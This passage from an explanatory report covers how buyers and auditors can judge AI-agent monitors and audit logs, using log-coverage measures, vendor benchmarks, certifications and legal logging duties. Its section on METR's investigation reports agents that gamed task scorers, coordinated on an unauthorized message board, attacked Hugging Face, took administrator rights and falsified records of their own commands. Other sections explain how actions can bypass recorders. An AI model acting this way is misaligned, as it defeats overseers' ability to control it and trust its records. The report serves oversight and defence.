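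Aegis, the tool-call monitor from Yuan and colleagues, reaches level 3 because it chains and signs its log entries, but the log contains only the calls that Aegis intercepted. The ranking also simplifies the choice between levels 1 and 2, because an append-only store run by another company may offer better protection than a hash chain that its owner can recalculate.

Signing an old log doesn't prove that its records are unaltered. As *Auditable Agents* points out, a signature can protect a record after it is signed, but someone may have changed the record before then.

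### Measuring completeness and detail

*Auditable Agents* also proposes measures of what a log contains about policy-relevant actions, such as tool calls, file operations and approvals. Each organization decides which actions count as policy-relevant. The action coverage rate is the share of these actions for which the log holds at least one field. Record fidelity is the share of required fields that the log holds for a covered action, averaged over all covered actions.

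Suppose an agent takes ten relevant actions, and each entry should give the operation, its arguments, its result and the person who approved it. The log has eight entries. Five contain all four fields, while three name only the operation. Then

action coverage rate = 8 / 10 = 80%,

record fidelity = (5 × 1 + 3 × ¼) / 8 = 72%.

Record fidelity leaves out the two actions with no entry, so neither figure alone shows how complete the log is. The log contains 23 of the 40 fields it should have, or about 58%.

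Even full entries may omit how the agent arrived at an action. Suppose a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. A log that shows only the successful email omits the earlier attempt. Lifecycle coverage is the share of phases like these that the log records. A log that shows nine of ten phases has 90% lifecycle coverage whether the missing phase contained one step or 1,000. Gap burden measures the length of the missing phases, in steps or time.

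Neither action coverage nor lifecycle coverage shows whether a missing phase went unrecorded or never happened. The paper suggests that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may be necessary to tell the difference. Like a monitor's coverage, both measures require an independent list of what happened, such as a kernel reference record.

Another measure is the share of rules for which an auditor can tell from the log whether agents complied. If the auditor can tell for 15 of a company's 20 rules, the share is 75%, even if agents broke all 15. The measure covers only rules that a machine can check, such as "a manager must approve this tool", not rules that require judgment, such as "do not reveal a customer's identity".

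The paper defines a run as auditable when each measure meets a threshold, but gives no guidance on choosing the thresholds. It also reports no test of all the measures together on a deployed system. For now, the measures are more useful as a list of questions for a vendor than as an established standard.

### A policy that the log cannot decide

Suppose a company requires its agent to get a manager's approval for every email that contains customer records. The log records each email's sender, recipient, attachment and time, but has no field for approval. The entry for an email would be the same whether or not a manager approved it, so an auditor can't tell from the log whether the agent complied.

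A million more entries of the same kind would not help. Let F be the set of fields that a policy needs and R the set that the relevant records contain. *Auditable Agents* allows a verdict only if

F ⊆ R,

meaning that every needed field is present. Otherwise the result is "undecidable". Ferrando's condition for an exact monitor rests on the same reasoning.

The test is too strict for some policies with several conditions. If the company also banned emails to outside addresses, an entry with an outside recipient would prove a violation whether or not anyone approved the email. The missing field prevents the auditor from confirming compliance, but the auditor can still find some violations.

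A separate approval system might supply the missing information. Its records would have to identify the specific email, because a note that a manager approved "an email" at 09:00 could refer to a different one. If no system recorded the approval, later analysis of the logs can't establish that it happened.

### The gap in Microsoft 365 Copilot's log

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can find and summarize a company's documents. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio found that Copilot could use a file without identifying it in the audit log. He noticed this while testing a product that relied on the log. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, an employee could exploit this to read files undetected, but the omission could also happen by accident.

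The accounts describe the gap differently. Korman writes that the log was empty, while heise online's *AI assistant* describes an empty log entry. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) specifies that the audit event lacked the file's name. If so, an investigator could tell from the log that someone had used Copilot, but not whether that person had read the salary file.

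Microsoft's response is known mainly from Korman's account:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 July | Korman finds the problem and reports it |
| 10 July | He notices that Copilot's behavior has changed |
| 2 August | Microsoft tells him to expect a full fix on 17 August |
| 14 August | Microsoft tells him it has no plans to disclose the problem |

Microsoft rated the flaw "important" but did not assign it a CVE, the public identifier for a known security flaw. It told Korman that the fix would reach customers automatically, so they did not need to install anything. Korman objected that customers still needed to know their logs might be incomplete. His objection is sound, because the fix doesn't add missing names to old entries. According to Korman, Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the problem about a year earlier, so logs may have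 been incomplete for a long time.

After the fix, Office 365 for IT Pros retested Copilot, and the audit record listed the files Copilot had used. One test can't show that every kind of request now produces a full record.

An investigator can also misread a correct log. Pistachio explains that when Copilot opens a file, the log contains a "CopilotInteraction" record instead of the "FileAccessed" event that appears when a person opens the file directly. A search for only "FileAccessed" events would miss Copilot's access. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* says the audit log omits the text of prompts and replies for privacy and security reasons.

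Entries can also fail to reach the customer's security tools. SANS's *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026) warns that Copilot's audit activity disappears from those tools without notice if the customer isn't subscribed to the right feed. A reviewer should therefore perform a known action and look for it in the tool that investigators use.

### When a missing entry means that nothing happened

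A company may want to use its log to show that an agent did not do something. According to Mishra and Sharad, a missing entry is meaningful only within a declared scope where all traffic must pass through the recorder. Outside that scope, the correct answer is "unknown".

If an agent can send email only through a working gateway that logs every message, the absence of a log entry is good evidence that the agent sent no email. That evidence is much weaker if the agent can also reach a mail server directly.

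Probability shows how much less. Let p be the auditor's estimate, before checking the log, that the action happened. Let c be the probability that the log would contain the action if it had happened. If the auditor finds no entry, the probability that it happened anyway is

p × (1 − c) / (1 − p × c).

Suppose an auditor puts the probability p that an agent took a particular action at 10%, then finds no entry for it in the log. If the chance c that the log would have recorded that action is 80%, the probability falls to about 2%. If c is 100%, it falls to zero. When an attacker deliberately takes an unrecorded path, c is near zero, so the missing entry leaves the probability at almost 10%.

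Mishra and Sharad argue that bypassing the recorder still leaves a trace, because the log may show no activity for a tool on the company's list when investigators would expect some. Such a gap can reveal a bypass, but it can also mean that the agent didn't need the tool that day. If the agent used the tool normally through the gateway and once outside it, the log would show no gap.

Even a complete audit log may not show which task each entry belongs to. Mishra and Sharad call the authority that a user gives an agent a "delegation", which may cover several sessions and helper agents. In one of their examples, an agent reads two documents, searches a chat channel, posts a draft summary and writes a report. Each of these five actions has its own trace identifier. Grouping the actions by time gives one task, grouping them by tool gives two, and grouping them by trace gives five. The entries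 don't show which grouping is right.

Another of their examples, with six actions, doesn't show this ambiguity, because grouping the actions by tool happens to produce the same groups as grouping them by trace. Their general proof still holds, since any record without information about delegations is compatible with more than one grouping.

In the proposed solution, the gateway attaches a delegation identifier to each action and links it to the authenticated user. In a simulation, grouping actions by trace recovered a median of 6% of a delegation's actions in one workflow and 4% in another, but all of them in a third. The proposed method recovered every action that passed through the gateway, but this follows from its design, so it is not an independent finding. In a small trial, the extra information added 247 bytes to each event and less than 0.3 milliseconds to at least 95% of calls.

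A delegation identifier shows whose authority the agent used, but it doesn't show what the user wanted. If planted text makes an agent send a file to an attacker, the action is still correctly logged under the user's delegation, even though the user never asked for it.

### What a monitor's recorded score shows

Logs are also evidence about the monitor. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) presents software that checks whether a record contains enough information to reconstruct a decision. It looks for 12 items, such as the exact model version, the tool calls and the identity of the monitor or of whatever scored the agent's work. Each item scores 1 if present, 0.5 if partial and 0 if missing, and the sufficiency score is the average.

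| Record | Present | Partial | Missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public trace of a programming agent | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.458 |
| Public trace of a web-research agent | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.458 |
| Log from Inspect, an evaluation tool | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.667 |
| Synthetic example | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0.833 |

The highest score belongs to a hand-built example, and the best real record scored 0.667. Four records are too few to establish what is typical, but the study does show that one agent's run can leave much better evidence than another's, even when both appear to have finished normally.

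Two of the 12 items don't come from the agent's record. The operator supplies the purpose of the review, and the software adds a statement of limits. Without these items, each public trace would score 0.35.

Records with the same average score can also differ in what they omit. Both public traces scored 0.458, but the programming trace does not identify a scorer, while the research trace has gaps in its messages and tool calls. The research trace would be more useful to a reviewer who wanted to know what had judged the agent's work, because it identifies a scorer. None of the four records identifies a monitor.

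Solozobov also built two synthetic records for an agent that handles payments, each with three risky steps. In one, the monitor scored all three steps. In the other, it scored only one and missed a money transfer and the deletion of a record. The software accepted the first run and blocked the second, even though both records named the same monitor.

The result depends on which steps count as risky. If only the transfer and the deletion count, coverage in the second record falls from one in three to zero. A company should therefore write its list of risky actions before it examines the log.

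A recorded score still doesn't show what the monitor examined. If an entry gives the transfer a suspicion score of 0.1, the monitor may have examined the amount, the recipient and the user's request, or only the word "transfer", and the entry would look the same either way. To show which, the log would need to contain the monitor's exact input, or a fingerprint of that input with a protected copy stored elsewhere. Even then, the log wouldn't show whether the score was right.

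Rerunning the decision might help, but none of the records contained enough information to do so reliably. For example, all the real records lacked an exact model version.

### Message text and sampling in OpenTelemetry

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does, and many monitoring products can read its data. It organizes records into traces, each of which follows one request or run, and spans, which describe individual steps. Its conventions for generative AI let different products use the same names for a model call or a tool call.

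Under the 2025 versions of these conventions, software was supposed to leave out the text of prompts and replies unless the user chose to include it. This protects private information, but a product that follows the conventions may lack the text that an investigator needs. Its trace may show that the agent called a model without showing what the user asked.

OpenTelemetry also allows sampling, which keeps only some traces to save money and storage. If the system keeps a random 10%, a harmful run has a 10% chance of appearing in the log. In the earlier example, a missing entry would lower the auditor's estimate only from 10% to about 9%.

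Some systems choose which traces to keep after a run ends, so they can keep every run with an error. They may still discard harmful runs, because a successful data theft may produce no error. Sampling is reasonable for measuring speed or cost, but a company that needs an audit log should turn it off for the actions its policies cover. A reviewer should check the settings and the version of the conventions in use, and run a test action to confirm that the trace contains the required text.

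### Comparing the log with other parties' records

Reconciliation means matching the entries in one record with those in another and investigating the differences. An agent's actions often leave traces in systems that belong to someone else, and each system can confirm something different:

| Source | What it can confirm | What it often lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Target system, such as a customer database | Which record changed, when, and under which account | The user's request |
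| Cloud provider | Use of a credential or a change to a cloud service | What a program did inside a rented machine |
| Network | The address, time and amount of traffic | The content of encrypted messages |

Suppose an agent's log lists 200 deletions from a customer database, while the database lists 212 under the agent's account. The company can match 196 entries across the two records. The four deletions that appear only in the agent's log may be failed requests, in which case any of those entries that report success are false. The 16 that appear only in the database may have bypassed the recorder, or another program may have used the same account.

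If the agent made all 16 deletions missing from its log, the log covers 196 of its 212 deletions, or 92%. This figure assumes that the database's own log is complete, because a deletion missing from both logs would not be counted.

Matching works best when both systems store the same request identifier. Matching by time is much less reliable. Suppose other programs make similar deletions at random moments, averaging six a minute, and the company accepts any deletion within five seconds of the agent's entry. The ten-second window around each entry then has a 63% chance (1 − e⁻¹) of containing at least one unrelated deletion, so a false entry could often appear to have support. Clocks that disagree by a few seconds make the problem worse.

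The company also needs to know who can change the second record. A database log is stronger evidence if the agent's account can't edit it or switch it off. Two dashboards that get their data from the same harness hook are not independent, so their agreement proves only that each received the same message.

Some actions leave no record with an outside party. If an agent only reads a password file on its own machine, the customer database, the cloud provider and the network may have no record of it. Reconciliation then requires a second sensor on that machine.

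## Vendor reports, certificates and independent tests

Many buyers have good reasons to rely on a vendor and its auditors, because they lack the staff, test machine and access needed to run a second sensor beside the monitor. A small company may have one person to review all its suppliers, and that person may never have written a prompt injection. If the monitor's classifier runs on the vendor's servers, the customer can't inspect it.

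Sharing the work also saves money. If a thorough test costs $60,000, 200 customers who each ran it would spend $12 million, while one test that they all accepted would cost them $300 each. An auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement may also examine source code and incident records that the vendor would not show to 200 customers. AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, similarly argues for outside assessment where a financial institution lacks the competence, independence or access to evidence to do its own. It made this argument in comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC would gain business from outside assessments, but its point about access is sound.

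A shared test helps the buyer only if it checks whether the monitor observes what an agent does. A vendor can pass a strict audit of its own office security while its monitor misses every scheduled job.

### Who chose the cases and who can repeat them

| Evidence | What it can support | Who chose the cases | Who holds the raw data | What an outsider can repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product description | What the vendor claims | Nobody, as there are none | Nobody | Nothing, until someone turns a claim into a test |
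| Vendor benchmark | Error rates on certain examples | The vendor | The vendor, unless it publishes them | The whole test, if the cases, settings and product are available |
| Dashboard export | What the product recorded | Nobody; the entries come from ordinary use, after any filtering | The vendor, the customer or both | A search of the same entries |
| SOC 2 report | Whether the vendor's controls meet set criteria | An accountant, who samples from the controls in scope | The accountant and the vendor | Very little |
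| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Whether an organization manages its AI work as the standard requires | A certification auditor | The auditor and the organization | Very little |
| AIUC-1 certificate | Whether an agent and its operator meet the scheme's requirements | Auditors and testers, within an agreed scope | The auditors, testers and certified company | Little without the test cases |
| Laboratory test | Performance on the laboratory's cases | The laboratory | The laboratory | Whatever the laboratory publishes |
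| Source review | What a particular version of the code can do | The reviewer | The reviewer and the vendor | The whole review, if the code is public |
| Test the buyer can rerun | Performance in the buyer's own setup | The test's author, then the buyer | The buyer | The whole test |

A dashboard export can look like stronger evidence than it is. AgentStatus used a Datadog product to check a test agent from 28 locations. The agent gave the capital of France as Berlin, and a check for the word "Paris" failed at all 28 locations. When the testers changed the check to look for "Berlin", all 28 passed, although the agent's answer was the same. An export from the second run would contain 28 successes that all depended on one badly chosen word. The product also kept no response text from passing checks, so a later reviewer could not have found the mistake in the stored results.

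A source review can find a missing hook that wouldn't show up in any log, but it can't measure how well a classifier judges new text. It also covers only the code the reviewer received, and a hosted product may run newer code. Toyoda and colleagues' guardscope pairs a review of the product's code with a live test, so a vendor could publish results that others can verify.

### What the certificates require

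In a SOC 2 examination, an independent accountant assesses a service company's controls against criteria for security and, if the company chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, and it lists the accountant's tests and any exceptions. These tests might show that the vendor removes former employees' accounts promptly or reviews changes to its software. Such controls matter for a monitor because an intruder at the vendor could read customers' prompts or switch off their rules.

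The criteria set no minimum recall for a security product. A vendor could include a promise such as "the service examines every tool call" among the commitments the accountant considers. The report would then give some evidence of coverage, but a reader would have to check how the accountant tested the promise.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organization manages its AI systems. It requires the organization to assess risks, assign responsibilities and review its own performance. Its list of controls includes monitoring AI systems in operation and deciding when to record event logs. An organization can leave out a control if it justifies the omission in its statement of applicability, so a reviewer should request that statement along with the certificate. The standard does not set a detection rate for monitors.

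AIUC-1 comes closer to testing detection. AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million in funding, and its founders came from Anthropic, McKinsey, the Center for AI Safety and METR, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*. The standards body BSI audits a company's governance, policies and operational controls for the certificate, and the scheme combines this audit with adversarial testing. An unofficial guide to the scheme's requirements, *Security*, lists two that bear on monitoring:

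- **B001:** A third party attacks the agent every quarter with methods such as prompt injection.
- **B002:** The company monitors for patterns of injection and updates its detection rules every quarter.

CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* similarly describes the second as requiring monitoring that can detect and respond to attacks. Neither summary gives a minimum recall, a maximum false-positive rate or a list of action paths.

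An agent could also resist the attacks without its monitor detecting anything, because the model itself may refuse, as in Trajectory Labs' test of auto mode. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the testers recorded the monitor's response to each attack separately from the agent's. The badge on a certified company's website does not show this, but the company may have the information, because it also receives a full audit report with evaluation results, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*.

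A certificate applies to a particular organization or agent. A bank's AIUC-1 certificate for its customer-service agent would not cover a monitor that the bank uses, and the monitor vendor's SOC 2 report would not cover how the bank configured the monitor.

A draft requirement from the security certification body HITRUST is more specific about frequency. An organization must check its AI model's outputs at least monthly for signs of an attack and to ensure that output filters work as expected. The draft's suggested procedures for assessors include confirming that a policy exists, written or unwritten. A company could have such a policy and do the monthly check even if its monitor misses half of all attacks.

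### NeuralTrust's July 2026 report

NeuralTrust sells classifiers that screen text going into and out of AI systems. In July 2026 it tested four of them and compared two of those with products from Amazon and Microsoft. It chose the cases and ran the tests itself, and it published detailed totals that readers can use to check some of its claims.

Its main test contained 10,800 jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its restrictions, and 10,800 harmless prompts. NeuralTrust claims a lead of 18 percentage points over AWS Bedrock Guardrails and 59 points over Azure "at matched false-positive rates". The published rates do not match:

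| Product and setting | Jailbreaks detected | False-positive rate | False alarms per 100,000 harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTrust, strictest threshold for an alarm | 91.2% | 2.1% | 2,100 |
| NeuralTrust, default | 92.0% | 2.3% | 2,300 |
| AWS Bedrock, most sensitive | 74.1% | 0.0% | Fewer than 50 |
| Azure Prompt Shields | 33.0% | 0.0% | Fewer than 50 |

For a matched comparison, NeuralTrust would have to raise its threshold until its false-alarm rate was close to zero, then report how many jailbreaks it still caught. It might still lead, but the report gives no result at such a setting. On a mix of 10 jailbreaks and 100,000 harmless prompts, NeuralTrust's product would catch about two more jailbreaks than Amazon's but raise more than 2,200 extra false alarms.

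NeuralTrust acknowledges an advantage on its own benchmark, which it built around its own attack categories and industry scenarios. Its release process adds another advantage, because a retrained model has to beat its predecessor on the benchmark before NeuralTrust ships it. Choosing models by their benchmark scores tends to inflate those scores, even if no model trained on the test cases.

The report also gives a total of about 129,600 scored inputs, which includes the 21,600 original prompts and ten altered versions of each jailbreak, with changes such as typing errors or look-alike letters. These variants test whether small changes defeat the classifier, but they are not 108,000 new kinds of attack.

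NeuralTrust tested the other two models on examples held back from the collections used to train them. A model can perform much better on such examples than on text from a new source, as Demirkiran and Ernstberger's crude classifier did.

One of these two models detects instructions hidden in the material that an agent reads, and NeuralTrust reports 99.8% detection. Two groups of poisoned documents supplied 10,534 of the 11,149 attacks, and the model caught practically all of them. Another four sources were closer to an agent's daily work:

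| Source | Attacks | Detected | Missed, calculated from the percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results returned by tools | 127 | 99.2% | 1 |
| Files in code repositories | 291 | 95.2% | 14 |
| Pages read by browser agents | 53 | 81.1% | 10 |
| Skill files | 38 | 100% | 0 |

The model missed about 25 of these 509 attacks, or 5%. Nearly all its misses came from these four sources, which made up less than 5% of all the attacks. For browser pages alone, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 11% to 31%. NeuralTrust deserves credit for publishing the breakdown and pointing out the weak result on browser pages. A buyer of a browser agent should use the browser-page result instead of the 99.8%.

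### AgentShield's 537 cases

*AgentShield Benchmark* is a public ranking of seven products on 537 test cases. Its maintainer, who uses the name doronp, disclosed on Hacker News in February 2026 that he also runs AgentGuard, the top-ranked product. He published the cases and the scoring code so that others could check the results.

The score combines a product's results on six kinds of attack with its speed, then subtracts a penalty for blocking legitimate requests. If f is the share of legitimate requests that a product blocks,

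penalty = 40 × f^1.3.

The test has 65 legitimate requests, including questions about computer security, medicine and history:

| Product | Score | Legitimate requests blocked, of 65 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentGuard | 98.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Deepset DeBERTa | 87.6 | 24 (37%) | 10.95 |
| StackOne Defender | 79.8 | 18 (28%) | 7.54 |
| Lakera Guard | 79.4 | 27 (42%) | 12.77 |
| ProtectAI DeBERTa v2 | 51.4 | 3 (5%) | 0.73 |
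| ClawGuard | 38.9 | 0 | 0 |
| LLM Guard | 38.7 | Not reported | Not reported |

Neither the 40 nor the 1.3 is based on a measured cost of false alarms. A product that blocked more than a third of the legitimate requests still came second. The choice of 40 also decides third place, because Lakera Guard would rank above StackOne Defender if the multiplier were below about 37. A buyer should therefore compare the separate results, using its own estimate of what a false alarm costs, and ignore the combined score.

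Open scoring lets readers make such checks. The website gives legitimate requests a weight of 15%, but the scores of AgentGuard and Deepset can be reproduced only by leaving out that weight and applying the penalty alone, as doronp's post describes. In the same post, doronp wrote that several products caught more than 95% of prompt injections but missed most unauthorized tool calls. This doesn't match the current table, where the three products above 95% caught at least 86% of tool abuse cases. The results may have changed since February, which is a reason to keep dated copies of a ranking.

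AgentGuard was tested differently from the other products. The vendor first submits a fingerprint of its model. The benchmark's operator then reveals a random number that selects the cases, and the vendor runs them on its own machine and returns signed results. This lets the vendor keep its model secret while making it harder to pick favorable cases or swap models afterwards. However, the same person runs both AgentGuard's vendor and the benchmark. The cases are also public, so a developer could adapt a product to them before submitting the fingerprint.

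Outsiders can rerun the test on the openly available products, but they have to trust the signed file for the winner's results. Even if the reported result is accurate, AgentGuard's record of no false alarms in 65 requests is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 4.5% on similar requests.

### Critics who also sell products

Carmel Labs, which sells AgentStatus, compared seven tools using six scripted scenarios. In these scenarios, the test agent either answered correctly, answered slowly, gave a wrong fact, refused a harmless question, returned an error or replied in the wrong language. Only one of the tools, Lakera Guard, was a security guardrail. The comparison is useful for finding set-up problems, but it provides almost no evidence about a security monitor's recall because none of the scenarios was an attack or a harmful action.

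Its conclusion also favors its publisher, Carmel Labs, which finds that all four existing categories of tools leave the same gap and then describes its own product as an attempt to fill it. The gap may be real, since Lakera Guard passed the wrong fact as safe, but Lakera Guard is meant to detect attacks, not to check facts about geography.

Readers need the raw data to interpret one result. According to AgentStatus, another tool, Checkly, required status code 200 (success) by default, yet its check passed when the agent's server returned 405, which means the server had rejected the request. Both statements can't be right unless Checkly treated the response in some unusual way. Carmel Labs offers its data and the test agent's source code on request, so a reader could settle the matter, but publishing them would have been better.

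The DKnownAI comparison had the same conflict of interest, and the company's own product came first. Mindgard's *The Guardrail Credibility Gap* criticizes this way of testing. It argues that vendors often claim at least 95% to 98% accuracy on public datasets full of obvious attacks. Buyers who test the product themselves may not know how to write a realistic attack, so they ask the vendor for advice and end up repeating the vendor's test. Mindgard compares the result with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars performed well in tests and much worse on the road.

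NeuralTrust's and AgentShield's reports support parts of this criticism. But Mindgard gives no product names, number of attempts or data for its further claim that its testers have bypassed every guardrail they encountered in work for customers. It advises buyers to hire independent specialists in attacking AI systems, a service Mindgard itself offers. The advice is still sensible, provided buyers ask Mindgard for the same evidence as any other supplier.

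### Recording where a score came from

Mozilla.ai, which publishes open software for running guardrails, has a practical answer to misleading comparisons. In its documentation, *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, each score has a record of:

- whether the score came from a publication or from Mozilla.ai's own measurement
- the dataset and its exact version
- which labels count as an attack
- the measure and the rule for choosing a threshold
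- the software that ran the test
- whether the guardrail's developer trained it on the same data

The software puts two scores in the same ranking only if the dataset version, labels, measure, threshold rule and test software all match. A missing score appears as a dash, never as zero. The documentation's sample entry gives a Deepset classifier a score of 0.91 on a collection of prompt injections and marks the result as contaminated because Deepset trained the classifier on that collection.

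These records would have exposed the mismatch in NeuralTrust's comparison and the missing results in AgentShield's last row. But they can't fix a poorly chosen set of cases. In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, Mozilla.ai tested guardrails on BIPIA, a collection of attacks hidden in emails, tables and news articles. BIPIA has no harmless examples, so Mozilla.ai added some from a different collection. A guardrail might score well just by telling the two collections apart. Adding the same emails and tables without the attacks would have been a better control.

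### What endpoint-security testing offers as a model

For many years, outside organizations have tested products that protect ordinary computers. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods. In its ATT&CK Evaluations, MITRE's staff imitate a known group of attackers on machines running a vendor's product. They record what the product detected at each step and publish the results without naming a winner.

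Several features of MITRE's evaluations would suit tests of agent monitors. MITRE reports results for each step, so a buyer can find the method that a product missed, much as with a table of action paths. In several rounds, it distinguished activity that a product had only recorded from activity that the product had identified as suspicious, which is close to the difference between coverage and recall. MITRE also marks detections that appeared only after a vendor changed its configuration during the test, and it has published plans that let defenders repeat many of the attacks. The 2024 round added harmless activity to test for false alarms, so earlier rounds offer little help in judging them.

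MITRE's evaluations have weaknesses too. Vendors choose whether to take part, and they learn in advance what kind of attacker to expect. MITRE declares no winner, so several vendors have each picked a favorable number from the same round and advertised it.

The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include laboratories and vendors, has a standard for how laboratories treat the products they test. Under the standard, a laboratory publishes its plan beforehand, discloses who paid, and lets vendors comment on and dispute the results. AMTSO checks whether the laboratory followed this procedure, but does not certify that the winning product is the best one.

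No established independent laboratory appears to have published a comparison of agent monitors as of late 2026. The closest is the guardscope study, by researchers from the companies AIFT and Standard Chartered and from Keio University, but it tested only a few products and did not measure recall. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes 55 measures for testing agents. This Internet-Draft, a proposal without the status of a standard, covers the security of agents, not the accuracy of monitors.

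HOL's *How the AI Coding Agent Runtime Security Benchmark Works* describes a test of the vendor's own product, Guard, with a real model and a fixed version of the software. Guard must let 110 ordinary tasks finish without interruption. It passes each of 46 protection cases only if the model attempts the forbidden action and Guard stops it, so a model's refusal can't count as a success for the monitor. HOL has published no scored run of this test and is unusually frank about the lack of outside results, claiming none until an outside reviewer takes part. Anyone can read and run the procedure, which makes the procedure more useful to a technically skilled buyer than a high score without a method.

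### What METR could establish from OpenAI's records

The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how much outside reviewers can learn when a company gives them its internal records. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

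OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs and the contents of a message board that the agents had set up without permission. The reviewers had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and could not run the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that nothing important to the report's conclusions was removed except where noted.

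METR found from these records that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. It also traced how the attack grew out of attempts to fool the software that scored the agents' tasks. Outsiders could not have checked any of this from a company's summary alone.

The first set of about 285 transcripts was incomplete. OpenAI had selected it by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR described the limits of this set in its drafts, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the message board and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set. METR then took a random sample of 100 messages and looked for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts contained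 a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

This check reconciles two records, so it can't reveal activity missing from both. METR did find some communication outside the board.

The agents had also interfered with the evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent had made the record of a command or its result differ from what happened. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to recognize, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. METR thought it unlikely that they had made important changes to the board's contents, but could not rule that out either. A reference record from a sensor outside the agents' reach would have helped with both problems.

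The amount of material also limited METR's review, which relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. METR caught several of the model's mistakes and expects that others remain.

The agreed questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well OpenAI investigated or whether its planned fixes were adequate. The report therefore provides good evidence about what the agents did but very little about any monitor. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has asked AI companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

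### Legal duties to keep logs

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and let the companies involved monitor how the system operates. The provider (usually the system's developer) and the deployer (the organization that uses the system) must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law requires a different period.

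These duties depend on the system's purpose. An agent that ranks job applicants or assesses people's credit will often count as high-risk, while one that updates a sales report usually won't. The Act does not make every seller of a monitor responsible for its customers' logs.

The duties do not apply yet. A law amending the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

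The AI Act sets no coverage figure for monitors and does not require a separate kernel sensor, so a company could meet the logging duty with records that leave out some of an agent's child processes. A vendor that says its product "supports AI Act logging" is therefore describing the product's features, not how many harmful actions it catches.

A buyer can use an audit under a state law, such as Illinois's Senate Bill 315, as evidence about a monitor only if the auditor tested that monitor, and not just the AI developer's safety policies.

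### What a reviewer should request

A reviewer can start with documents that the vendor should already have:

| Request | What the reviewer can check with it |
|---|---|
| Results for every benchmark case, with the input, correct label, score, verdict and any timeout | Whether the totals are right, and which kinds of cases the product misses |
| The test cases, or a sample and a fingerprint of the full set | Whether the cases resemble the buyer's work, and whether the vendor later changed them |
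| A list of training data and its overlap with the test | Whether the product had an unfair advantage |
| A list of hooks and supported action paths for each operating system and harness | Which actions can never reach the monitor |
| The full SOC 2 report, the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with its statement of applicability, or the AIUC-1 audit report | The product, period and controls that the auditor covered, and any exceptions |
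| An unedited log of one test session, with definitions of its fields and counts of lost events | Whether an investigator could reconstruct the session |
| Reports of past logging failures | Whether older records may be incomplete |

The vendor should provide the settings behind each published result, including the threshold, the time limit for a verdict, what happens when that limit passes, any sampling, and whether the product was blocking or only monitoring. The reviewer then needs to compare them with the settings of the installation that the company plans to use. If they differ, the published error rates may not apply.

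For the same reason, the vendor should give the versions of the monitor, its rules and its classifier, and of the harness, model and kernel used in the test. If the classifier is hosted, the company using the monitor needs notice of each change, or at least a dated version identifier in every log entry.

Some of the most useful evidence requires permission that a standard contract may not give. Before signing, the company could ask for a clause like this:

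> The customer may test the monitor in an isolated environment with its own test cases, before purchase and after each significant update. The customer may also run an independent sensor on its own machines, export all logs and verdicts in a documented format, and share the results with its auditors and other customers. The vendor will report any known period when the monitor lost or failed to record events, even if the customer does not need to install a fix.
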